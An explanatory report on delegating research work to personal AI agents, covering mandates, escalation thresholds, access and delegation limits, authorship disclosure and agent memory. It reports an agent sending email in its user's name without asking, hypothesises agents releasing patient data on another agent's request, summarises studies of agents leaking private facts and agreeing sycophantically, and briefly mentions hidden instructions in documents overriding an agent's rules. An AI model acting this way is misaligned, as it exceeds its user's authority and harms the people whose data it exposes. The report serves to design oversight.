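# Delegating Research Work to Personal AI Agents and Deciding When They Must Ask a Human

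## Personal agents in a research collaboration

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person, its user, using that person's accounts, files and stored context. A chatbot can explain how to file a travel claim, while a personal agent can find the receipts in the user's mailbox, fill in the form and send it. According to Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*, an agent can also start work on a schedule or a trigger instead of waiting for a question, and it builds up a long-running profile of its user, while a chatbot keeps a limited record of past conversations. Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* contrasts personal agents, which work across everything an individual does online, with agents that companies run for single business functions, such as processing invoices.

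The idea of personal agents is much older than the products. In 1994 the computer scientist Pattie Maes described software that would act as a personal assistant and learn its job from its user and from other users' agents (quoted in Azhar, 2026, *Your agent, whose interests?*). In 2000 the Electric Elves deployment gave the members of a research group agents that rescheduled their meetings.

Increasingly, researchers who write papers together each have their own agent, and one person's agent can affect colleagues who never instructed it. The group has to decide what each agent may do, what it may store and pass on, how the agents divide the work, and when an agent must stop and ask a person.

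### Mandates, escalations and thresholds

A mandate is the written statement of what an agent may do, with which resources, until when, and for whom. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out digital work, describes a delegated task in similar terms, as an objective, constraints, resources, permissions, and conditions for completion. For a continuing responsibility, it adds the conditions to maintain, an agreed interval, and criteria for closing or renewing the responsibility. A modest mandate might read, "Keep the reference list of the grant application complete until 15 January, with read access to the group's library and write access only to the list, on behalf of the lead applicant."

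To escalate is to hand a decision to a human instead of acting on one's own judgement. An agent must escalate when its estimated probability of being right, p, is below the escalation threshold, t, and acts otherwise. If t = 0.9, the agent acts when p is 0.93 and asks when p is 0.85. Where t should lie depends on how much time each escalation takes from the people asked and how long it delays them, and on the loss when the agent acts and is wrong, including loss to people other than its user.

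The comparison can lead the agent to act when it should have asked (a missed escalation) or to ask when it could safely have acted (a needless escalation). If the agent's estimates stay the same, raising t can only make the agent ask in cases where it would otherwise have acted, so missed escalations can't increase and needless ones can't decrease.

For some actions, a group may want an always-ask rule, which requires a human's approval however confident the agent is. Muse, Meta's personal agent, has such a rule for purchases. For other tasks, users can let Muse act without asking and choose how long that permission lasts, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). Which actions should have an always-ask rule is still an open problem for this whole class of products, as Shivam notes.

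A case from August 2026 shows why the mandate should be in writing. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said that Instinct, a start-up's personal agent, had sent an email in her name before showing it to her. Al Bayan's *Instinct: a smart personal assistant or a Trojan horse?*, which retells the story from TechCrunch, says the email was ordinary, but Stanton had expected the agent to check with her first, and she disconnected her mailbox. Judged only by the harm the wording did, the agent chose well. But Stanton evidently regarded the decision to send as hers, and on that view this was a missed escalation. A team therefore needs to define "being right" before it can set a threshold for it, and to write expectations like Stanton's into the mandate before it can fairly test an agent against them.

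### One person's team and several people's agents

Several agents working on one project may all serve the same person. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) describes an experimental feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which a team of agents exchange messages and work through a shared task list. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports a similar prospect for users of OpenAI's Dots. Such a team may do its work badly, but it has only one user, whose interests settle any disagreement and who can answer questions about those interests.

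Agents that serve different people have separate loyalties. Exame describes how Anthropic tried this out in Project Deal, an internal market for used goods. Sixty-nine employees each received a $100 budget and told an agent what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. The agents posted offers and bargained in Slack channels without consulting their users at every decision. In the round where the goods really changed hands, they closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. An agent that disclosed its seller's lowest acceptable price would have helped the buyer at its own user's expense. In parallel rounds, more capable models obtained better terms than weaker ones, and participants did not always notice.

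The participants were volunteers from one company who traded things like snowboards under rules fixed beforehand. Co-authors do not usually haggle, but they do have to agree on deadlines, author order and who does the tedious work. If a researcher's agent conceded too much on these, the researcher would probably be no quicker to notice than the sellers were.

When agents belong to different people, passing information between them can also break a confidence. The agents in a Claude Code team have separate working contexts, but they serve the same user, so sharing facts among them wrongs nobody. Dorothy Chang, a venture capital investor, faced this problem when she put 14 agents belonging to different people into an online chatroom for 30 minutes while their users had dinner in New York. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about as their humans had a dinner party* reports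 that her rules barred the agents from posting links and let them share only information their users had permitted them to share.

Unlike an agent that works with only one person, an agent in a research group must also work out whose decision it faces. It can get this wrong even if its threshold for asking is well set. Its own user may be willing to say yes but lack the authority to do so.

All of this assumes that an agent is on its user's side. Azhar worries that Muse will stand between its users and everything they buy, while the company that runs it has its own commercial interests. In a research group, that company becomes another party to the collaboration, even though no co-author invited it.

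### Products in late 2026

Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026. A little over a month later, more than 10 million people had downloaded the app, according to Sensor Tower data cited in Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*; ChatGPT's mobile app had 3.7 million downloads in the same period after its release. Downloads partly reflect curiosity, but the article also reports that Muse retained users at about the same rate as ChatGPT. Muse was then available only in the United States and Canada, and Meta opened it to adults in the UK in November.

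Instinct is smaller, with more than 100,000 users by mid-September according to Al Bayan, which cites The Information. People use it by text message and need an invitation or a place from the waiting list. OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September. In October a subscription that included them cost $100 a month, according to The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, which also reports that Anthropic was testing its own agent, Duet. Dots reached the $20-a-month Plus tier on 2 December, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users of its $20 per month Plus tier*. They are also active by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, so a researcher whose institution has that plan may get an agent without seeking one. Other personal agents include Google's Gemini Spark and, according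 to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*, Microsoft's Autopilot and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot.

These agents deal mostly with people and websites. Muse can call American businesses to book a haircut or ask for a quote. Some websites restrict agents. Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, and the restaurant platform Resy has locked out users whose agents kept checking it for tables.

So far, agents belonging to different parties are linked mainly in commerce. In October Meta previewed a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for connecting personal agents with businesses, which Exame distinguishes from connecting one person's Muse to another's. Google's 2025 Agent2Agent standard gives agents from different suppliers a common way to present what they can do, pass on tasks and follow up on replies. In a pilot, agents of the food distributor Gordon Food Service and its supplier Tyson Foods used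 it to exchange product and sales information, while each company kept its tools and internal information private. Two laboratories would need a similar structure, but the account is a Google Cloud case study of a test.

At a press briefing on 1 December 2026, Samir Ahmed, who leads the work on Dots at OpenAI, said the company wanted Dots to be able to communicate with each other but was not actively working on it. For now, a research group without spare programmers will probably connect its agents through channels built for people. A user can add Instinct to a group chat, and OpenAI announced in September that Dots would come to Slack and Microsoft Teams. This is clumsy, but the people in the channel can read what the agents write there.

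### What is particular to research

Companies mostly advertise personal agents with household examples, such as an unexpected rise in an internet bill or a price drop on a television the user already bought. Mistakes in these tasks tend to be small and mostly affect the person who delegated them. Research differs in several ways that matter for when an agent should ask a human.

Unpublished ideas lose some of their value when disclosed, and disclosure can't be undone. Even sharing them with a co-author's agent carries some risk, because the agent also helps that co-author with other projects, perhaps with a competing group, and may use what it has read in one project to help with another. The agent's provider may also use what people share with it. Meta, for example, uses interactions with Muse to help develop its AI by default, but users can turn this off.

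A user may not have the authority to approve an agent's use of restricted data. Permission to use patient records, for example, comes from some combination of the patients' consent, an ethics committee and a hospital's rules. An approval button on the user's phone doesn't help if the user cannot give that permission, and it may do harm, because the agent then has a recorded approval that isn't valid.

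If one author's agent invents a reference, it embarrasses all the paper's authors, including those who do not use agents. Credit also becomes harder to assign, because the contribution statement has to say who carried out the analysis when an agent did it on one person's behalf with another person's code.

Xu and colleagues use the term "work persistence" for the range from responsibility that ends when the agent delivers a result to responsibility that continues across stages and later events. An agent's responsibility for a literature search ends on delivery, while its responsibility for a paper continues through co-authors' comments, submission and referees' reports. Over those months, the agent has to keep track of what it is still responsible for. Permissions expire in that time, people change their minds, and an answer that a user gave in the first week may no longer hold in the tenth.

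Perhaps the most important difference is that errors carry over into later work. Suppose a wrong choice in data cleaning takes one hour to correct on the day it is made, and each finished piece of work that depends on it takes another two hours to redo. Once a figure, a results section and two tables depend on it, the correction takes nine hours. The error is also harder to find by then, because the figure, text and tables are all consistent with each other. An agent will underestimate the work an error will cause if it bases its estimate on the state of the project on the day it acts.

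### Mei, Tomas and Ruth

The example throughout is an invented collaboration. Mei, a postdoc, leads a paper on whether poor sleep after heart surgery predicts which patients return to hospital. Tomas, a statistician at another university, designs the analysis. Ruth, a physician, holds the data set, which contains sleep readings from wrist sensors. Her hospital lets her share summary tables with Mei and Tomas, but not patient-level data, in which each row describes one patient. Tomas writes the analysis code, Ruth runs it at the hospital and returns the summaries, and Mei turns them into figures and text. Each of them has a personal agent. The paper is due in four weeks, and the agents will face five decisions before then.

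| Decision | What an agent could do without asking | Who bears a mistake | Whether the group can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a meeting | Mei's agent shifts the weekly call from Thursday to Friday | All three, in lost time | Yes, with another message |
| Choosing an outlier rule | Tomas's agent drops readings more than three standard deviations from the mean | All three, and later readers | Yes, at a cost that grows each week |
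| Sending a draft figure | Mei's agent sends the main figure to Tomas's agent for checking | Mostly Mei | No |
| Requesting patient-level data | Tomas's agent asks Ruth's agent for the rows behind a strange average | Patients, Ruth and her hospital | The request, yes; a release, no |
| Submitting the paper | Mei's agent uploads the version it takes to be final | All three | In part, by withdrawing the paper |

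Moving the meeting is the easy case, and even there Mei's agent may not know that Ruth sees patients on Fridays.

An outlier rule determines which extreme measurements the analysis leaves out. A reading of 19 hours of sleep may come from a loose sensor or from a very ill patient, and if it comes from the patient, the rule removes the kind of person the paper is about. Statisticians can defend more than one rule, and the choice could decide whether the paper reports an effect. Tomas's agent might put its chance of being right at 0.95, but there is no fact to check that number against. If someone chooses the rule after seeing the results, readers may also suspect that they chose it to get the result they wanted.

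Sending the figure could cause harm even though Tomas is a co-author, because the draft contains an interpretation that Mei has not yet discussed with anyone, and Tomas's agent also helps him work with other laboratories.

The request for patient-level data involves two agents with different mandates. For Tomas's agent, asking is easy and might even count as diligence. The danger is that Ruth's agent might treat a polite request from a colleague's agent as enough reason to send the data. Neither Tomas nor Mei can authorise the release, and whether Ruth can do so alone depends on her hospital.

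By the last day, Mei's agent may have the files and the journal password, and may estimate a 0.99 probability that the draft is final. It still needs Tomas and Ruth to approve that version, because medical journals generally expect every author to do so.

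## Deciding what an agent may do and who answers for it

The surest way to stop Mei's agent from submitting the paper too early is to withhold the journal password. Much of a mandate consists of similar choices about what an agent can access, and a group can make them before it knows how reliable the agent's judgement is.

### Writing a mandate

A group starts by listing the tasks it wants to hand over, though it can leave out trivial ones. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that the overhead of arranging and checking a delegation can exceed the value of a short, routine task.

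The group then sorts the tasks by whether it can undo the result, who bears the consequences of a mistake, and how easily someone can check the work. For example, it can undo drafting an email but not sending it. Tomašev and colleagues include reversibility and ease of checking in their list of eleven task characteristics. They don't list who bears the consequences, but this matters in a research group because Mei can accept a risk to her own time and not on behalf of Ruth's patients.

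These properties interact. A wrong outlier rule is easy for Tomas to correct only if somebody notices it early, and such a rule is hard to notice. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing hard-to-check work until someone can verify the result of each piece. This partly works for a results section. An agent can copy numbers from Ruth's summary tables into the text, and anyone can compare the two. Interpreting the numbers and choosing the outlier rule, however, don't become easier to check in smaller pieces. An agent can suggest an answer to such questions, but a person should decide.

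Mei's agent can act freely on tasks that are easy to undo, easy to check and affect nobody else. It must always ask a human before sending unpublished work or submitting the paper. For most tasks in between, the group sets an escalation threshold.

The agent should get the narrowest access to accounts and files that its work allows. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes limits on tasks ("draft the report") from limits on resources (this folder, read-only). It argues for relying mainly on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce them without interpreting anything. A read-only folder stays read-only even if the agent reads a hostile instruction hidden in a document. The same hostile instruction may override an instruction not to share "sensitive data", which also depends on what the model takes "sensitive" to mean.

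Writing such limits for many systems is tedious, so South and colleagues suggest that the user describe them in plain language and then review the formal rules a model produces from that description. They acknowledge that users may miss errors in the translation. Mei has only a few folders to share, so she would do better to set the permissions herself. She may have to set them in the file store. When Tomašev and colleagues reviewed the Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting models to tools, it had no built-in way to limit a tool to read-only access.

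A spending limit caps how much money an agent can lose, but not the other harm it can do. An end date ends its access even if nobody remembers to withdraw it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes separating ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent permission for a fixed period. Under this proposal, when Mei's mandate expires, her agent loses its access, but she is still responsible for what it did.

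Finally, the mandate names the person who answers for each result. That person should be able to check the work and stop it. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which people without real control over an outcome are there only to take the blame. Mei would be in that position if the mandate made her answer for the statistical analysis just because she leads the paper. Tomas can read the code, so he should answer for the analysis.

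### When an agent passes work on

When agent A hands part of its task to agent B, B's permissions for that work must be a subset of A's, P(B) ⊆ P(A), so B may do nothing on A's behalf that A could not do itself. Tomašev and colleagues go further and give B only the permissions its part of the task requires. For example, if Mei's agent can read the summary tables and edit the draft, a helper that checks references should be able to read only the reference list. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed technical standard, also bars any step from granting more permissions than the delegator has, and it requires systems to validate the whole chain of delegation.

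Money needs a stricter rule, because helpers who each stay within the agent's limit can still exceed it together. If Mei's agent has €40 to spend and gives each of three helpers a limit of €40, they can spend €120 in total. The helpers' limits must add up to no more than what remains of the €40.

The subset rule is also not enough when the agents belong to different people. Ruth's agent needs access to the patient-level data to run Tomas's code. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into misusing its legitimate access. Tomašev and colleagues have malicious outsiders in mind, but a polite request from Tomas's agent could have the same effect. Ruth's agent therefore needs a limit on what it returns as well as on what it reads.

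Responsibility should be traceable in the opposite direction. In the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, if A delegates to B and B to C, then B must check C's work and answer to A for it, even if C made the mistake. This arrangement relies on contracts between the agents that withhold payment until someone has verified the work. Agents in a research group have no such contracts, so a person has to answer for each delegation. If Mei's agent asks Tomas's agent to check a figure, and Tomas's agent uses a helper, Tomas answers for the check. But it would be unfair to hold him responsible for a task he never heard of. A sensible rule is that Mei remains responsible until Tomas accepts the task, either himself or through a clause in his agent's mandate.

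For long chains of delegation, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask its user to renew its authority. A research group can use only the second option, since a personal agent can't compensate anyone or answer to an ethics committee.

### Showing that an agent has authority

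People outside the group won't have read Mei's mandate. South and colleagues explain that, under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, someone can be bound by what their representative reasonably appears to have authority to do. It is unclear how this applies to AI agents, but a judge held Air Canada responsible for information its chatbot gave. If Mei's agent promises an editor a revision by Friday, a private clause in her mandate forbidding promises may not help her much.

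Agents often act under their users' identities, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), so the service they access can't distinguish the agent from the user. The alternative is an access token (a digital pass) that names both.

South and colleagues build on this idea. Mei would first sign in to an identity provider, such as her university, and register her agent there. She would then sign a delegation token that refers to her identity and the agent's, and states what the agent may do and when that permission ends. A service would check the signature and both identities before granting access. The check would show Ruth's hospital that Mei had authorised the agent to ask for a file, but not that she had any right to it.

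For requests between agents, they suggest that the receiving agent restate the permission in exact terms, such as read-only access to two named columns, and ask the user or the requesting agent to approve it. That wouldn't be enough for patient data, because Tomas can't release it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose using "delegation capability tokens" to pass authority from one agent to the next. A token might allow an agent to read a single project folder, and each agent could add restrictions before passing the token on. To verify the work, each agent would sign a report on the agent it delegated to.

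Neither work reports a test of its design. South and colleagues add their own delegation token to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which websites already use for permissions and sign-in. They leave to future work how reliably plain language can be translated into rules. Tomašev and colleagues offer their tokens as illustrations. *AESP* (2026), which proposes a payment protocol for agents, describes their framework as conceptual and its implementation as still open.

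Delegation chains are the least developed part. OAuth 2.0 was designed for a single step from one application to one service, and *AI Identity* (2026) found no widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable chain of delegation. For now, a group will probably have to record any steps after the first in its own shared log.

### What "Claude, for Ada" shows

A label such as "Claude, for Ada" on a message indicates that Claude wrote it on Ada's behalf. Stemma, the prototype that uses this label, authenticates only Ada's token, according to *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026). Anyone who holds the token could post under the label, including another agent or Ada herself. In the paper's own demonstration, people wrote the replies signed "Claude, for Ada" and "Codex, for Ada" and posted them through the mechanism that agents use.

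The system would also have to authenticate the agent to support the claim about Claude, using a credential that Ada's other software can't use. Even then, Ada might not have read the message. Her co-authors can reasonably expect her to answer for the message, since she is in charge of the token, but they shouldn't take it as her opinion. The group will also need to know which tool did the work when it submits the paper, and the label is weak evidence of that.

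### Authorship and accountability

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations that many medical journals follow. It updated them in January 2026. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four conditions:

- a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data
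- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically
- approving the version for publication
- agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work

Chatbots should not be authors because they can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Humans are responsible for whatever AI contributed. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, extends the argument to systems that can do research independently. He argues that users must oversee these systems, disclose what the systems contributed, and answer questions about the research.

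The ICMJE text gives chatbots and image creators as examples and doesn't discuss personal agents that correspond with one another, but its conditions affect them too. Tomas arguably hasn't reviewed the draft if only his agent has, and he hasn't approved anything if his agent sends Mei an approval without asking him. Authors should also be able to identify which co-author is responsible for which part, so Tomas and Ruth have a good reason to ask to see Mei's mandate.

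Authors should describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. Use in analysis or figures belongs in the methods section, and help with writing belongs in the acknowledgements. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section new in 2026, ICMJE asks users to name the tool and its purpose. The Royal Society's journals ask authors to state which elements of the work AI generated, according to *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*. The medical journals JCI and JCI Insight now require an explicit disclosure statement in every published manuscript, according to *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

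Many authors don't comply with such rules. Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, describes Yi Bu and Yongyuan He's study of more than a million papers. Most papers with suspected AI text had no disclosure of it, whatever the journal's policy. The method could not reliably distinguish language polishing from text that AI wrote outright, so some of the undisclosed use may have been minor. In a group with three agents, some omissions could be honest mistakes, because people may not remember by the time of submission which agent drafted which paragraph. A log of who drafted what, kept from the first day, would help prevent such omissions.

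### A mandate for Mei's agent

Mei's mandate could fit on a page. The right-hand column shows what Tomas and Ruth could check without taking Mei's word for it.

| Clause | What the mandate says | What Tomas or Ruth could check |
|---|---|---|
| User and end date | The agent acts for Mei for 28 days. All its access then ends. | The expiry date on the shared folder |
| Files and accounts | It may read the summary tables and reference library, edit the draft and post in the project channel. It has no access to the journal account. | The folder's permissions, but not what else the agent can read on Mei's computer |
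| Money | It may spend €40 on computing, including what its helpers spend. | Nothing, unless Mei shares the bill |
| Moving a meeting | It may move the weekly call to a time all three have marked as free, and must announce the change. | The calendar |
| Outlier rule | It may not choose or change the rule. It reports doubts to Mei and Tomas. | The rule's history in Tomas's code |
| Draft figure | It always asks Mei before sharing a figure. She approves the version and the recipient. | What reached them, but not what went to others |
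| Patient-level data | It may not request or accept any. If some arrives, it leaves the file unopened and alerts Mei and Ruth. | The hospital's record of releases, but not later copies |
| Submission | It may prepare the files. Mei submits them after Tomas and Ruth have personally approved that version. | Their own approvals, and the journal's messages |
| Passing work on | It may give helpers reference checks and formatting, with read-only access. Helpers may not delegate further. | The log, but not whether it is complete |
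| Records | It logs what it wrote or changed, and with which tool. | The log, against the draft's version history |
| Other decisions | It asks Mei when its estimate of being right is below the agreed threshold. | Very little from a single case |
| Who answers | Mei answers for the agent, the text and the figures, Tomas for the analysis, and Ruth for releasing data. | Their signatures |

The journal's messages are a useful check because ICMJE recommends that editors copy all listed authors on all correspondence. If the journal follows this advice, Tomas and Ruth will soon find out about a premature submission, but too late to prevent it.

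Clauses about access are the easiest to check because someone other than Mei's agent keeps the record. Checking clauses about conduct depends largely on Mei's word or on a log that her agent writes. It therefore helps to turn a rule about conduct into a limit on access where possible. For example, withholding the journal password keeps the agent from submitting the paper. Mei could also limit how the agent shares the figure by letting it post text but not attachments in the project channel, though it could still describe the result in words.

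## What an agent stores about its user

Mei's agent loses access to the project folder after 28 days, but it keeps any notes it made from the files. It may have recorded that Mei likes short emails, that Ruth sees patients on Fridays, and that Tomas doubts the sensor data. The access limits in the mandate don't cover these notes, so the group also has to agree on what the agents may store and for how long.

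### Kinds of stored context

| Kind | What it is for | How the agent writes and retrieves it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | Mei doesn't have to repeat instructions | She says "keep my emails short", and the agent applies this to later drafts | An ethics committee gets a curt reply |
| Inferred profile | The agent can anticipate what she wants | The agent derives it from her behaviour, and often loads it into every conversation | She declines three Friday meetings, and the agent wrongly concludes that she never works on Fridays |
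| Past conversations | Work can continue where it stopped | The product saves them automatically and searches or summarises them later | A plan she dropped in week one returns in week three |
| Unfinished tasks | The agent can finish what it started | It keeps a list with deadlines and checks it on a schedule | It chases Tomas for code he has already sent |
| Knowledge about third parties | The agent can work around other people's commitments | It picks this up from emails, calendars and documents | The person concerned can't see the note or correct it |
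| Credentials | The agent can use her accounts | She signs in or supplies a password | The login outlasts the project |

The language model doesn't need to read credentials, because other software can enter a password for it. tbreak reports that Muse can work in a browser with credentials its user supplies. Users should enter credentials on the login page or in a password manager, because a password typed into the chat can end up in the agent's memory.

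A user's stored preferences can be out of place in messages to other people. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models leave them out of such messages when they don't belong. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that abandoned ideas from old conversations stay in the record and interfere with later work. A user can tell the agent to ignore an old idea but can't easily check that it does.

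How an agent retrieves its memories matters as much as what it stores. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of memories, as text, to the start of each conversation, so the model's context includes all of them whatever the task. Other systems retrieve only the memories that seem relevant to the request, and sometimes select the wrong ones.

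### What users can see and delete

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of details that users asked it to remember, according to OpenAI. Users can now correct or delete items in a memory summary or a list of saved memories, but OpenAI warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Telling ChatGPT not to mention something changes its answers but leaves the original chat, file or email in place. Memories from OpenAI's browser have separate controls. These controls are for ChatGPT in general, so a researcher who uses Dots should check whether they also clear the agent's notes on its ongoing tasks.

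Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), so its user relies on Meta to store and delete what the agent learns. Meta says its older assistant, Meta AI, shares remembered details between accounts linked in Meta's Accounts Center. A researcher who links a personal account to a work account would therefore mix what Meta AI remembers from each.

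Disconnecting an account stops the agent from fetching anything new, but it doesn't delete what the agent has already copied or concluded. If Mei's agent noted from her mailbox that Ruth sees patients on Fridays, the note remains after Mei disconnects the mailbox. For Google apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI lists disconnecting the app and deleting saved memories as separate steps. Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, which compares Muse, Instinct and Dots, advises people who give up an agent to wipe its memory as well as disconnect their accounts. Disconnecting does delete some data in some products. Meta's *How to disconnect apps from AI glasses* says that it removes "associated data" from Meta AI, though it is unclear whether this includes conclusions drawn from the data.

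Independent testing suggests that users can't rely on these controls. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people with about 83 personal attributes each, and disclosed these attributes in ordinary conversations with the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They deleted the chat histories but kept the long-term memory, then compared what the memory screen showed with what the agent revealed when questioned. ChatGPT's screen showed 39.8% of the attributes, but the researchers found evidence that it had stored 80.7%. The figures for Claude were 25.3% and 31.3%. Gemini and Copilot showed nothing on screen, although they had stored 33.7% and 39.8% respectively.

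The researchers also deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still disclosed the right value in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions, Copilot in 23.8%, Replika in 13.4%, Claude in 0.6% and Gemini in none. Claude's rate is too small to mean much, since the model that graded the answers was wrong about 1% of the time. The exact numbers are also unstable: Copilot's rate fell to 1.9% when the researchers had supplied the same attributes in a different way. But they had chosen unusual values that a model would be unlikely to guess, so a rate of one in four is hard to explain unless some record survived.

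Users can also create memories by accident. When the researchers pasted documents containing phrases such as "remember this", the share of attributes that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, and Claude's rose from 31.3% to 47.0%. Suppose Ruth emails Mei, "Remember that the patient in bed 14 withdrew," and Mei pastes the email into her agent to draft a reply. The agent may treat Ruth's sentence as an instruction and store a fact about a patient.

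### How stored facts reach the wrong people

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) measured how often models pass on stored facts they should have held back. Their standard was contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting where someone first shared it. They gave each model the memories of ten invented people, with about 147 facts and 46 tasks per person, and each task was to write to a recipient such as a landlord or a loan officer. GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task from the viewpoint of three attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.

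When GPT-5 drafted every message five times, it revealed 25.1% of the facts at least once in a task where they were inappropriate, and it included 56.6% of the facts that the tasks required. GPT-4o revealed fewer inappropriate facts (14.8%) but also omitted more of the required ones. In one message to a company's benefits coordinator, a model gave the file number of the user's divorce case.

With a single draft per task, the share of facts that GPT-5 had leaked rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. This share can't fall as tasks accumulate, because a fact counts as leaked once it has reached one wrong recipient. That is a sensible way to count, since nobody can take a disclosure back. If each task independently has a probability p of revealing a given fact, the probability that the fact has leaked after n tasks is

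1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 40, this is 33%. In practice, some facts leak much more easily than others. If they had all been equally likely to leak, going from one draft to five would have raised GPT-5's 9.6% to about 40% instead of 25.1%.

A larger memory also increases leakage. In a separate test, Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts constant and added more inappropriate ones. Violations rose steadily, while the models conveyed the necessary facts as completely as before. An agent that stores fewer irrelevant facts should therefore leak less without doing its work any worse.

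When told to share as little as possible, GPT-5 leaked less but also omitted more of what it needed to say. Training seems more promising. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that after 48 tasks, a small model had leaked about 26% of the facts without special training and less than 5% with it. However, a research group can't retrain Muse or Claude, and a provider's changes can make leaks more likely. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model for helpfulness can make it more likely to bring up private details from memory where they don't belong.

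Personal agents also talk to one another. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) paired each of the ten people from *CIMemories* with each of the other nine across 49 tasks, which gave 4,410 dialogues. Each agent could read only its own person's memories. Under a neutral prompt, the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked about 1.6% of the facts that were inappropriate to share in one-turn dialogues and 4.9% in six-turn dialogues. (The rates in the paper's table are ten times those in its text, but both show the same threefold increase.) But Qwen3-8B leaked about as much in one turn as in six, and Llama-3.1-8B's leakage rate rose only 1.4-fold, from a lower level.

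In the longer dialogues, most models leaked at the highest rate in the first or second turn, so shortening conversations would prevent only some of the leakage. An instruction that explained contextual integrity reduced leakage by about 60% on average and barely affected how well the agents completed their tasks. This is more encouraging than the result for GPT-5, perhaps because the agents were told to consider whether each disclosure suited the recipient instead of simply to disclose less. Pressure to finish the task raised leakage by 39%.

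A stored fact can also do harm without leaving the user's own conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 500 cases. In 200 of them, memories from one part of the user's life could distort an answer about another, and the median failure rate was 53%. In another 200, a stored belief could lead the model to agree with the user when it should have been objective, and the median failure rate was 97.8%. Everyday rates are surely lower, because the researchers searched for cases that make models fail and counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad. Still, if Tomas's agent has stored that he distrusts wrist sensors, it may recommend an outlier rule that discards too many readings.

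The remaining 100 cases tested whether the models used memories that were relevant, and they exposed a drawback of retrieving only memories that closely resemble the question. At a strict setting, this method cut distorted answers from 50% to zero and undue agreement from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%. Using a second model to choose the memories gave a milder trade-off but hardly reduced undue agreement. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the most effective measure is to keep unsuitable memories from being stored or indiscriminately reused. The models in all three benchmarks are older or smaller than those behind the leading agents of late 2026, so the rates may have changed, but the risk of disclosure still grows with repeated use.

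### Private, shared and mixed stores

If each agent has only a private store, which no other person's agent can read, confidences are easier to keep, but the agents' records can stop matching. For example, if Tomas changes the outlier rule, Mei's agent may keep describing the old one in the methods section. A shared store, which every agent in the group can read, solves this problem, but it also gives everyone whatever any agent writes there, including mistakes. Jarin and colleagues warn that shared memory can spread a privacy failure from one compromised agent to the rest. Sharma and colleagues describe PiSAs, a benchmark that examines leaks through agents and shared memories in workplaces.

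A mixed arrangement suits most research groups. Each agent keeps its notes in a private store by default, and the shared store holds only what the project needs, such as decisions, file versions, deadlines and people's availability. An agent may propose a shared entry, but its user approves anything that comes from a private source. The two stores should be separate files with separate permissions, so that an agent working in the shared channel can't load private notes. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a boundary between audiences that likewise doesn't depend on which model the agent uses.

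Strict privacy protects employees but makes problems harder to investigate. Even administrators can't see what Atlassian's workplace assistant Rovo remembers about a user, according to Atlassian's *What is Rovo memory management?*. A group with a similar product can't inspect a departing member's store and has to take that person's word that it contains nothing it shouldn't.

### Retention, correction and departure

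Every entry should record its source, its date, the person it concerns, who may read it, and when it expires. Without the source, nobody can tell which entries to remove when a fact turns out to be wrong.

The agent can keep stated preferences until the user changes them. Inferences are less reliable, so it should delete them after, say, 30 days unless the user has confirmed them. It should remove tasks from its list when they are completed, and delete a fact about a colleague when the task it was stored for ends. Credentials should expire with the mandate. The group may have to keep records of the analysis for years, but these belong in the project archive, where an agent won't load them into unrelated conversations.

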